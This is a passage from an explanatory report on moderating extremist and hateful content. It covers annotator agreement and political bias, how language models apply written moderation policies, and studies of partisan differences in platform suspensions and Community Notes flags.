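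Some judgements about a stranger's words are easier to reproduce. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters used a four-level clinical scale to judge suicide risk in posts, and kappa for each pair was between 0.94 and 0.96. However, they judged only 20 posts, and the researchers used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Clinicians assessing risk also share a purpose, which political opponents discussing extremism lack.

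### One team's labels

A dataset can hide disagreement among the people who labelled it. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) uses 839 quotations from 48 people, including politicians, campaigners, extremists and terrorists. Three members of one team sorted the quotations into centrist, extremist and terrorist without seeing names or conferring. The researchers merged the answers into one label per quotation, which gave 681 centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist. They reported that the software they then trained correctly detected extremism 81% of the time and terrorism 97%.

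The description of the labelling doesn't include how often the raters agreed. The totals count a quotation that two raters called extremist the same as one that all three did, so they don't show how many of the 130 were unanimous. Even a high kappa would have shown only that three colleagues interpreted the words similarly, because the raters included no outsiders and weren't chosen for a mix of political views. The software's score has the same limit, because it measures how well the software reproduces this team's judgement.

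The study's definition was also a problem because it described a person, and the raters had only a quotation. It defined an extremist as "someone with vocal opposition to fundamental values including democracy", which is close to Britain's 2011 definition. The raters had to infer what sort of person would say the quotation, and people with different politics might well infer differently.

### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

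Giving raters a definition may not help them agree much more. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people about 20 German tweets from the refugee crisis. Of these people, 25 saw Twitter's short definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was.

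Agreement was poor with or without the definition. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. The usual minimum for such research is 0.80, or about 0.66 where some uncertainty is tolerable. The researchers themselves reached only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of tweets, although they knew the published definitions well.

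The definition did affect what people wanted done. Those who saw it would have banned 32.6% of the tweets on average, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. The people who saw it also gave the same answer to "is it hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases. They seem to have accepted the rule's authority but disagreed about what it covered. The study was small, but it suggests that an operator can't assume that users who accept a policy understand it in the same way.

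Longer instructions can increase agreement much more. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, which invite raters to give their own opinions, from prescriptive guidelines, which tell them to apply one stated reading whatever they think of it. The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

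| What the raters received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about "the criteria for hate speech", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People with the short definition agreed with each other no better than people giving their personal opinions, and both groups tended to split over the same posts. Those with the short definition had probably filled its gaps with their own views, and the detailed guidelines left far fewer gaps.

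Nobody seems to have repeated this three-way comparison since 2025, but newer datasets give some idea of how far the result extends. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 on 10,193 tweets, after annotators received detailed guidelines and cultural training. It had no comparison group without guidelines, so agreement may have been high because the posts were easy to classify. *POLAR* (2025), a dataset about political and social polarisation in many languages, used standardised guidelines throughout, yet agreement was only moderate in most languages. Its researchers point out that some terms have no direct equivalent across cultures. The POLAR results and the moderate agreement that Tonneau and colleagues' trained annotators reached under Twitter's policy suggest that 0.78 is towards the upper end of what a platform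 should expect.

### Who chose the reading

Suppose one platform's guidelines classify a call for parliament to overrule the constitutional court as extremist, and another's classify it as ordinary politics. If both sets of guidelines are clear, raters on each platform will agree with one another almost perfectly, but the two platforms will make opposite decisions. Kappa can't show which platform is right, because each group of raters is applying its own guidelines.

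Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose which belief to put in the guidelines, and they warn that the choice may disregard minority views if the people who hold those views have no part in it. Like Wallach and colleagues, they favour writing the belief down so that outsiders can challenge it.

Detailed guidelines can make neutral application more likely, because raters on both political sides follow the same instructions, but they don't make the justification for those instructions neutral. The platform still has to defend its guidelines to people who would have written them differently, and it can't use the raters' agreement as an argument, because it told the raters how to decide.

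An operator could use both kinds of guidelines, applying its policy prescriptively and then asking a politically mixed group for their own opinions of a sample of the same posts. The comparison would show where the policy differs from what people mean by extremism, and whether it differs more for one political side. This is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the range of opinion on each post takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters, and most datasets use only a few.

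### Raters' politics and beliefs

When raters give their own opinions, their ratings vary with their politics. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism without being given a definition of either. More conservative raters tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.44), as did raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.57). Political leaning accounts for about 19% of the variation in these ratings and racist beliefs for about 33% (the squares of the correlations), though the two overlap.

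The rater's race made less difference. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59. A platform that balanced its raters by race alone could still have a panel with unbalanced opinions. Conservatives were more lenient than liberals about some posts but more likely to find posts in African American English offensive, even when those posts expressed no hostility.

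A second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Racist beliefs were still linked to lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with ratings. A rater's beliefs about the subject of a post may therefore predict their rating better than their political leaning does.

It's less clear how much of this remains when raters have a definition. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, gave 34 Americans the same written definitions and had them label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election, with three people labeling each post. For hate speech, pairs of raters agreed on 91% of posts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32 because so few posts qualified. Raters further to the right applied the label slightly more often (correlation about 0.14).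 Only three of the 34 were Republicans, and each rater judged about 88 posts, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of that pattern.

An agreement score can also miss political bias. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their political affiliation significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, but not whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted it. Yet they agreed most on the subject, with a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.43 on vaccination and 0.45 on regret. Democrats and Republicans also agreed with each other on the subject about as well as either group did with independents.

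This is possible because kappa doesn't measure which party the disagreements hurt. Suppose two moderators who support rival parties disagree on ten posts out of 100. If each flags five that the other would leave up, and the ten posts come equally from both parties, neither party is worse off. If all ten posts come from party A, and only the moderator who supports party B flags them, that moderator is probably biased. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases, so to tell them apart, the operator has to break the disagreements down by the politics of both the rater and the author.

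Researchers can seldom do this with existing data. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half of them (78) report nothing about who the annotators were. Only three report the annotators' political leanings. At least 48 settle disagreements by simple majority vote, so the final labels don't show whether anyone dissented.

Partisanship can also affect which posts people judge. Martel (2024) cites evidence that participants in community fact-checking, where people choose what to check, are more likely to flag posts from the other side. A platform that relies on user reports to find extremism could send its moderators mostly one party's posts, even if the moderators themselves are even-handed.

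### What people want removed

People can agree on how to classify a post and still disagree about what to do with it. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans false political headlines and told them that fact-checkers had established the headlines were false. The probability of wanting a headline removed was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. Republicans were also more than twice as likely as Democrats to call removal censorship.

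The researchers considered three explanations for the gap. People might disagree about the facts, protect headlines that help their own party, or have different views about removal in general. About a fifth of the ratings still described the headlines as accurate, but when the researchers repeated the analysis with only people who accepted that the headlines were false, the gap was much the same. Favouritism explained less of the gap than views about removal did. The probability that Democrats were willing to remove a headline was 0.64 if it suited their side and 0.75 if it didn't, while Republicans treated both kinds alike. Most of the gap therefore came from different views about removal.

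People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to remove. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* reports a survey of 2,564 people on four topics. Holocaust denial was the only one on which supporters of both parties and independents held similar beliefs about the facts. Appel and colleagues report that there was still a 30% partisan difference over removing it.

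Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Illusory interparty disagreement*. They asked 3,357 Americans to imagine running a social media platform and say what they would do about posts attacking Black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people. Democrats and Republicans were both more willing to remove attacks on Black and Jewish people than attacks on white people, and both became more willing to remove posts as the language got more severe. The party of the person posting made almost no difference. The main disagreement was that only Democrats prioritized attacks on Palestinians over attacks on white people.

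The parties did disagree about how much to remove. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove a post, and the gap reached 25 points for dehumanising language. Democrats also underestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on Black people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on white people.

The two surveys' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Both found that Democrats want more content removed than Republicans do, and neither found that people mainly want to silence their opponents. Solomon and colleagues also report that the parties would rank posts in roughly the same order of urgency. If so, the dispute is largely over where to set the threshold for removal. That helps a platform that wants to write one policy for everybody, but any threshold it chooses will still be closer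 to one party's preference.

The survey is limited evidence that people would agree about individual posts, because it shows agreement about categories, which is easier to reach. Respondents read descriptions that told them who the target was and how severe the language was. Ferrara's experts had to work that out from the posts themselves, and often couldn't agree. Two people may both want to remove dehumanising posts but disagree about whether calling politicians parasites is dehumanising.

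Preferences about removal can also change. Appel and colleagues mention research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech. A platform that set its threshold halfway between the parties would have to keep moving it.

### Which disagreements better wording can reduce

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Wang and colleagues' first recruits often answered "true" to everything or "false" to everything, until the researchers admitted workers with better records. Carelessness can also be less obvious. Ferrara cites a study of ratings used to train AI models, in which the same person often judged equivalent prompts differently. In 18.6% of cases, leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. An operator can detect inconsistent raters by showing them the same post twice. The remedy is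 better screening, training and pay, because a careless rater will misapply even a good definition.

Other disagreement comes from unclear wording. Wang and colleagues' definition of hate speech covered both identity-based hostility and false statements that damage a person's reputation. A rater who saw a lie about a presidential candidate could reasonably have followed either the definition or the ordinary meaning of "hate speech". Splitting the category in two would probably have raised agreement without changing anyone's opinion.

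Testing a draft helps to find such faults. Before labelling their full dataset, the annotators for *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) tested their categories on 500 examples of hate speech. They disagreed, among other things, about where harsh criticism becomes dehumanising language, and wrote decision rules to settle it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that annotators also record which guideline they relied on for each post. If two annotators cite the same guideline but label the post differently, the guideline is probably vague. If they cite different guidelines, the two may conflict, and if neither can cite one, the guidelines have a gap.

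Another suggestion, from Ross and colleagues, is to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024) describes a scale for radical content that runs from no radicalisation, through expressing radical views, using propaganda, associating with radical groups and dehumanising outsiders, to calling for violent action. A scale lets raters record that a post is nearly extremist. But the steps on this scale differ in kind as well as degree, so raters may disagree about whether a group's logo is worse than an insult. The platform also still has to decide at which step to start removing posts.

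Raters with different values can sometimes still agree on labels. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines got people to set their opinions aside and apply somebody else's, though their own opinions presumably didn't change. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) classes disagreement that follows from raters' identities as irreducible, which is right about their opinions but not always about their labels.

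Suppose a policy on threats doesn't specify whether to count a post calling for a minister to "get what traitors get". Some raters will flag it, and others will dismiss it as bluster. The platform then adds a rule that such posts count as threats. Nearly all the raters now flag the post, and measured agreement (kappa) rises. The raters who thought it was bluster still think so, as do many users, and they will now object to the rule.

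## Whether language models can apply a written policy

Once a platform has settled on a rule, people or language models must apply it to millions of posts. Human raters need training whenever the rule changes, but the platform can give a language model the new text in seconds. This approach, called policy-as-prompt, uses the policy text itself as the model's instructions. How well it works depends on how closely a model follows the text and whether different models follow it in the same way.

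### From policy text to verdict

Suppose the imaginary network wants to enforce its ban on promoting violent extremism this way. Its staff write a prompt, the text that instructs a language model. It contains the policy, a description of the task and the form the answer should take. The network's software attaches each post to the prompt and sends both to the model. The model returns a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning, and the software removes the post, leaves it up or passes it to a person.

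A conventional classifier learns from posts that annotators have labelled, not from the policy itself. If a social network later decides to allow news reports that quote extremists, somebody has to relabel the affected examples, which Palla and colleagues describe as often impractical. Policy-as-prompt puts the written policy in a language model's prompt, so staff can make the same change by editing a sentence.

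However, Palla and colleagues point out that a large set of labels smooths out individual mistakes, because one annotator's misreading is a small part of the whole. If a prompt leads a model to misread a rule, the model may misread it on every post. Palla and colleagues also cite studies in which merely replacing a prompt's paragraphs with bullet points, or changing its capitalisation, affected a model's performance. *Case as Judge* warns that slightly rewording a policy can change decisions about the same posts.

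A complete specification has to include the exact prompt, the model, its version and its settings, because platforms that publish the same policy but use different models are running different filters.

*Case as Judge* avoids the sensitivity to wording by classifying each new post according to past decisions. The label of each stored case that is similar enough to the post counts as one vote, though someone still has to choose what counts as similar. Staff change the policy by relabelling cases.

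### A model built for the job

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two language models trained to apply whatever policy an operator supplies. Anyone can download them, and the larger one fits on a single high-end chip, according to OpenAI's page *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. In the version that Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents, the policy becomes the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions. The model reasons about the text being checked and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

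OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model did this for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. The figure was 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much bigger general-purpose model, and 52.2% for a model that OpenAI kept for its own use.

These figures understate how often the models were right on each policy, because one mistake under any policy made the whole answer wrong. The report doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean that the model was right about 93% of the time on each, or about 86% if there were five. On a public set of moderation examples from 2022, both safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either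 is low.

Neither test shows how well the models apply a definition of extremism. The report gives each model an extremism score of about 92%, but this measures how often the model avoids producing unsafe material when used as a chatbot.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and warns that reasoning about every post on a platform takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own internal model assesses. A platform that copies this arrangement will apply its written policy only to posts that an older kind of filter has selected, so it won't apply the policy to extremist posts that the filter misses.

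### Four models, three definitions

The most direct evidence on extremism comes from Nikolaev and Mattheis, who wanted to estimate how much extremist text AI developers use in training. They drew 200,000 random documents from Dolma, a public collection of training text largely from the web, and had four language models each judge every document under three definitions of extremism, from the British government, Berger and Schmid.

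The prompt described the model as an expert in political language. The model had to judge whether the document satisfied the definition, ignoring its source and author, and answer only "Yes" or "No". In a fourth run, the prompt contained all three definitions, and the model had to judge whether the document satisfied any of them. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 are older models with roughly 70 billion parameters (numerical settings) each, while Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 are newer and less than half that size.

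| Documents flagged | Berger | Schmid | UK | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 | 1,058 | 587 | 1,262 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 373 | 680 | 519 | 986 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 | 329 | 315 | 526 |
| Gemma 4 | 301 | 205 | 195 | 390 |

Under Berger's definition, Llama flagged four and a half times as many documents as Gemma, and under the UK definition three times as many. Berger's definition was the broadest of the three when Llama applied it and the narrowest when Qwen 2.5 did. An operator who wants a broad filter therefore has to choose the definition and the model together.

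Raw agreement would have hidden all this, because flagged documents were so rare that Llama and Gemma must have given the same answer on at least 99.2% of the collection, even under Berger's definition.

Changing the definition while keeping the same model also made a large difference. Gemma flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition and 195 under the UK's. Of the 343 documents it flagged under at least one definition, it flagged 153 (about 45%) under both. The equivalent overlap was 37% for Llama and 61% for Qwen 3.5.

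Schmid's definition and the UK's gave more similar results. Nikolaev and Mattheis had another model, GPT-4o mini, recheck every flagged document. Among the documents it confirmed, the sets found under these two definitions differed by an average of 8.4% for Gemma and the Qwen models. The researchers call the two definitions almost equivalent in practice.

That is surprising, given how differently they treated the revolutionary party leader who hopes to win an election. But a random sample of web text probably contains few cases like the party leader's and many crude attacks that either definition would cover. A platform can expect more disagreement over posts that users appeal.

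### The union check

The fourth run combined the three definitions in one prompt to test whether the models applied them consistently, which Nikolaev and Mattheis call a union check. Any document that satisfies Berger's definition, for example, also satisfies at least one of the three. A consistent model should therefore flag more documents with the combined prompt than with any single definition, and most of its earlier flags should reappear.

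Llama applied Berger's definition inconsistently. It flagged 1,356 documents under that definition alone and 1,262 with a combined prompt that asked whether a document met any of three definitions, including Berger's. It should have flagged all 1,356 again with the combined prompt, but it flagged only 906 of them and gave contradictory classifications for the other 450.

Qwen 2.5 did best on this check, with at least 96% of its flags under each definition reappearing. For Gemma, 97% of flags under the UK definition reappeared, but only 77% of those under Berger's did.

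If a model doesn't flag a document under any of the three definitions separately, it also shouldn't flag it with the combined prompt. Even Qwen 2.5 did badly on this test. The published overlaps imply that of the 986 documents it flagged with the combined prompt, at least 212 were ones it had not flagged under any single definition. For Gemma, the figure is at least 66 of 390. Perhaps a longer list of things to look for makes a model more likely to answer "Yes". Nikolaev and Mattheis suspect that Qwen 2.5 has robust but "opaque" criteria of its own, which don't quite match the definitions it is given.

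When GPT-4o mini rechecked the flags using the combined prompt, it confirmed only 21% of Llama's under Berger's definition, compared with 58% of Gemma's. The recheck narrowed the range of the four models' totals under that definition from 301–1,356 to 176–286. A second model can evidently make different filters behave much more alike. Some of this similarity was inevitable because a single model could reject flags from all the others, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o mini was right.

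### An expert's reading

Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition, and judged only 10 to be extremist. Five of these had been flagged under the UK definition, three under Schmid's and two under Berger's. Of the 10, nine were right-wing and one was left-wing.

Six other texts were hate speech without any extremist narrative, four were news articles about extremism or terrorism, and one argued against extremism. A list of banned words also mistakes texts about extremism for extremist texts, but both language models had received the whole text. The remaining nine included the discussions of local politics and the disguised far-right text described earlier.

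The exercise measured how closely Gemma's use of each definition matched one expert's concept of extremism, so it doesn't show that Gemma applied the UK definition better than Berger's. The expert, Mattheis, used none of the three definitions, and counted a text as extremist if it contained known extremist narratives, promoted extremist figures or repeated extremist conspiracy theories. Four of the ten texts from Berger's definition were hate speech, and Berger counts verbal attacks on an out-group as hostile action, so Gemma may have applied that definition correctly to some of them. The samples were also small. With ten texts for each definition, the true share of extremist documents could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81% for the UK definition and from 3% to 56% for Berger's.

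Another expert might have sorted the texts differently. Nobody checked the more than 199,000 documents that Gemma didn't flag, so the study has no measure of recall. The researchers therefore give only a minimum estimate, that at least one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech. They chose models small enough to run on one or two graphics processors, so the results don't show what the largest models can do.

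### What models do without a definition

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems judged more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Four were general-purpose language models, and the other three were moderation services, including ones from OpenAI and Mistral. The researchers deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so any criteria the models applied were their own. They built the hateful sentences by combining 125 groups with the same insults and calls to action, so they could change only the target.

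Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service gave attacks on "woke people" an average score of 0.42, while Mistral's gave them 0.94. Attacks on Christians averaged between 0.59 and 0.97, depending on the system. These gaps partly reflect different scales, since OpenAI's service appeared to flag sentences above 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.63.

Scale can't explain the services' disagreement about praise. The researchers also wrote positive sentences about each group, including members of the Ku Klux Klan. Mistral's service scored the positive sentences about Klan members above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Mistral's service treated the group's name as decisive, while OpenAI's responded to the friendly tone. If a platform's policy doesn't cover praise for hateful organisations, the result will depend on which supplier's system it uses.

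The sentences were artificial, and the systems are now old. The study also didn't test whether a written definition would have made the systems consistent.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how definitions affect AI systems' labelling of slurs that members of the targeted communities sometimes use with pride. Eight systems, mostly from 2024, labelled 300 posts that had each been labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. The systems' agreement with the majority of these people was poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Adding definitions of proud and derogatory uses to the prompt improved agreement for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but reduced it for Llama 3 and another model.

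ShieldGemma, a Google model that estimates the probability that a text breaks a policy, seemed to improve most. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.06 for derogatory uses as well as by 0.13 for proud ones. The statement had partly made the model more lenient in general, which a platform could have achieved by raising the probability at which a post is flagged.

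Adding definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models used the definitions' vocabulary to justify opposite verdicts, so an explanation in the policy's words is weak evidence that the policy produced the decision. OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it received.

### Different readings of AI developers' own rules

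AI developers have the same problem with their own rules. Some train their models to follow behaviour specifications, which set out how the models should respond to users. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four developers more than 300,000 generated requests that set one value against another, such as business success against fairness. The models' behaviour diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

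They also gave three models the full text of OpenAI's specification and asked each to judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and kappa across all three was 0.42. If Claude and o3 had differed only in strictness, they would have agreed on about 87% of responses instead of 68%, so they must also have read the rules differently.

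In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model being tested wrote one. o3 judged that the response complied, because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. The specification doesn't settle whether an accurate but selective account meets that requirement.

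The same document tells models to "assume an objective point of view". In a scenario about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the compliance check found that both broke this principle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a truly neutral position may not exist in such cases. Adding "apply this policy neutrally" to a platform's prompt is similarly open-ended, and the platform would do better to state which cases the model should treat alike.

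The researchers designed their requests to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often about routine ones. Disagreements among OpenAI's own models were also useful for finding violations, since all five broke the specification in 9.7% of the scenarios where they differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. A platform could test a draft definition of extremism the same way, by giving it to several models and rewriting the passages they apply differently.

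### Borrowing from the courts

Judges use conventions of interpretation, called canons, to limit their discretion when they apply ambiguous texts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on language models. Five models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules, adapted from the document that the AI developer Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

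To reduce disagreement, the researchers told all five models to interpret the rules in the same way. They tried twelve strategies, including a narrow one based on the literal text and a broad one based on the rule's purpose. For the five most disputed rules, giving the models a strategy generally reduced disagreement, though some strategies helped with only some rules. Without instructions, all five models tended to read the rules broadly. A ban on promoting extremism will probably remove more posts when read that way, so a platform that wants a narrow reading should ask for it in its instructions to the model.

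The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. Software proposed new wordings, and one model judged them using each of the twelve strategies in turn. The researchers looked for wordings that produced the least disagreement, measured by entropy. With two possible answers, entropy is 0 when all the judgements match and 1 when they split evenly. If one of the twelve judgements differs from the rest, it is about 0.41.

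One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The software changed it to say that responses must not "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. This is because a literal reader could fail a cake recipe under the old rule for doing nothing to discourage torture, whereas every reader will pass it under the new one. But the new rule also allows a response that describes torture with indifference.

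Seven people compared the selected rewordings with the originals, and most found no substantial change in meaning. He et al. accept that some revisions change the meaning, and that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

Software that rewords a definition of extremism to increase agreement might replace "undermine democracy" with "call for the cancellation of an election". Models would apply the new wording more consistently, but it would no longer cover a campaign to let parliament overrule the constitutional court. The platform's policy staff need to see the posts that would be treated differently before they adopt a rewording.

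### The case for written policies, and a critique

Policy-as-prompt still has advantages over trained classifiers and large teams of moderators, including consistency. In Chance and Chang's study, three of the five systems that wrote explanations produced practically identical ones in three separate runs, whereas human raters sometimes contradict themselves. The union check shows that a model's agreement with itself can fail when the prompt changes, but with the same prompt, two users with identical posts are likely to get the same verdict.

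Speed is another advantage. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that operators can put new rules into effect in hours instead of weeks. They can also test a draft policy on last month's posts to see what it would remove, which is much harder with human moderators.

Written reasons also help, despite the doubts about them. Majumdar and colleagues had their models quote the exact policy passages that supported each decision. They asked for the quotations after the decision, so a model may have looked for a justification only then. But a reviewer can still check whether the passage exists and covers the post, which isn't possible with only a score such as 0.62.

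A platform can also edit a policy written in the prompt to correct it. Chance and Chang could change the behaviour of systems that took their policy from the prompt, but not of two others whose policies were built in through training. One of those two flagged every proud use of a slur as harmful.

In July 2026, Neumann, Turk and colleagues argued in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that prompts can't govern a platform by themselves. The technical part of their argument is that a platform's policy is only one layer of the model's instructions, and is supposed to give way if it conflicts with the developer's. This is less of a problem if the platform can download the model and run it with its own system message, although the developer's training still affects the result.

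Human moderators do more than decide cases. They discuss difficult ones, learn how their community uses words, and help policy writers find rules that don't work. Neumann and colleagues also fear that this knowledge will disappear if a model does the work, and that communities will start to write whatever rules the model can handle. They argue that a model can't be held accountable for a decision, so it should only assist people.

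This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and a platform that uses policy-as-prompt can still keep human reviewers and a proper appeals process. But saving moderators' time is one of the main reasons to adopt it, so platforms will be tempted to cut the staff who would notice when a rule is failing.

### What stronger models would change

Some of these failures are plain errors, and better models should make fewer of them. A capable model ought to tell a news report from propaganda, and it shouldn't contradict itself as Llama did. Even the models that Nikolaev and Mattheis tested show signs of progress. GPT-4o mini confirmed 62% of Qwen 3.5's flags under the UK definition but only 43% of those from Qwen 2.5, an older model more than twice the size. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that larger models' verdicts on hate speech were less affected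 by clues to the speaker's linguistic identity.

Other disagreements arise because the policy's text supports more than one answer. For example, the UK definition supports either answer for the preacher who wants a religious state where only believers may hold office. A stronger model will probably detect the ambiguity, but it still has to give one answer if the prompt allows only "Yes" or "No".

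A language model may pick the same reading of the definition every time. If most large platforms used that model, their decisions about the preacher would match. The definition would be as ambiguous as before, but a researcher measuring agreement would see no sign of it. Something in the model's training would have determined which reading it picked, and neither the policy's writers nor the preacher's followers could learn what that was from the policy.

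Operators can prevent this by letting the model answer "ambiguous", as the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study could. They could also run each post twice, telling the model to read the policy narrowly the first time and broadly the second, and send the post to staff if the verdicts differ. The preacher's post would probably get different verdicts. The staff would then have to decide whether barring unbelievers from office counts as destroying democratic rights, and they could add their answer to the published policy, where the preacher's followers and opponents could both read it.

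## What deployed filters do to political speech

A running platform is harder to study than a language model under test, where the researcher can see every post the model judges. Once a platform removes a post, outside researchers can no longer check whether it broke a rule. Most outside studies of political bias therefore start with what is still visible, such as which accounts have disappeared.

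### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in *Nature* in October 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

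The researchers also looked at the news links these users had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites for trustworthiness. Critics of earlier work had objected that fact-checkers lean left, so politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites too. Under both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

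The researchers conclude that even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would suspend more people on one side. For example, if each low-quality link gave its author a 1% chance of suspension, regardless of politics, a user who shared five such links would have a 4.9% chance of losing the account, and one who shared 20 would have an 18.2% chance. If everyone in one political group shared five links and everyone in the other shared 20, the gap in suspensions would look much like Twitter's. The 1% and the five links are invented, so the close match is not evidence of Twitter's real rule, but any small percentage would produce a ratio of nearly four to one.

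The analysis doesn't rule out bias by Twitter, as David Rand, one of the researchers, says. Twitter suspends people for many reasons besides misinformation. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, it announced that it had suspended more than 70,000 accounts for spreading the QAnon conspiracy theory. People who post campaign hashtags also aren't typical of voters. The link between conservatism and low-quality news is better supported, because the researchers found it in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

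The reasoning also applies to extremism, since unequal suspensions are evidence of bias only if both sides behave alike. But the numbers don't measure extremism, because sharing an unreliable news site isn't extremist. Somebody would have to measure each side's extremist posts separately. That would be harder, because the fact-checkers and the balanced groups broadly agreed about news sites, whereas a balanced group might well split along party lines if asked whether a campaign against the constitutional court is extremist.

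### When users do the flagging

If left-leaning fact-checkers caused the gap, it should shrink when people of all political views do the flagging. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tested this in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, using Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users attach corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

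Between January 2023 and June 2024, X users proposed 218,382 English-language notes on posts by Republicans and Democrats, and 60% were on Republicans' posts. Of the 19,569 notes that users of differing views rated helpful, 70% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats'. If the 60% share only reflected more Democrats volunteering, or Democrats being keener to correct opponents, requiring agreement across the divide should have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened. A random sample of 474,394 posts also suggests that Republicans didn't outnumber Democrats on X.

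The size of the gap depends on how the researchers infer a user's party. The ratio is 1.7 with one method and 2.1 with another. Volunteers also choose which posts to check, so the notes can't be used to count all the misleading posts each party wrote. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to professional fact-checkers.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checkers with a similar system. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and focused its automatic searches on severe violations. No comparable study of Facebook before and after these changes seems to exist, so their effect on each political side is unknown.

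### What counts as a fair comparison

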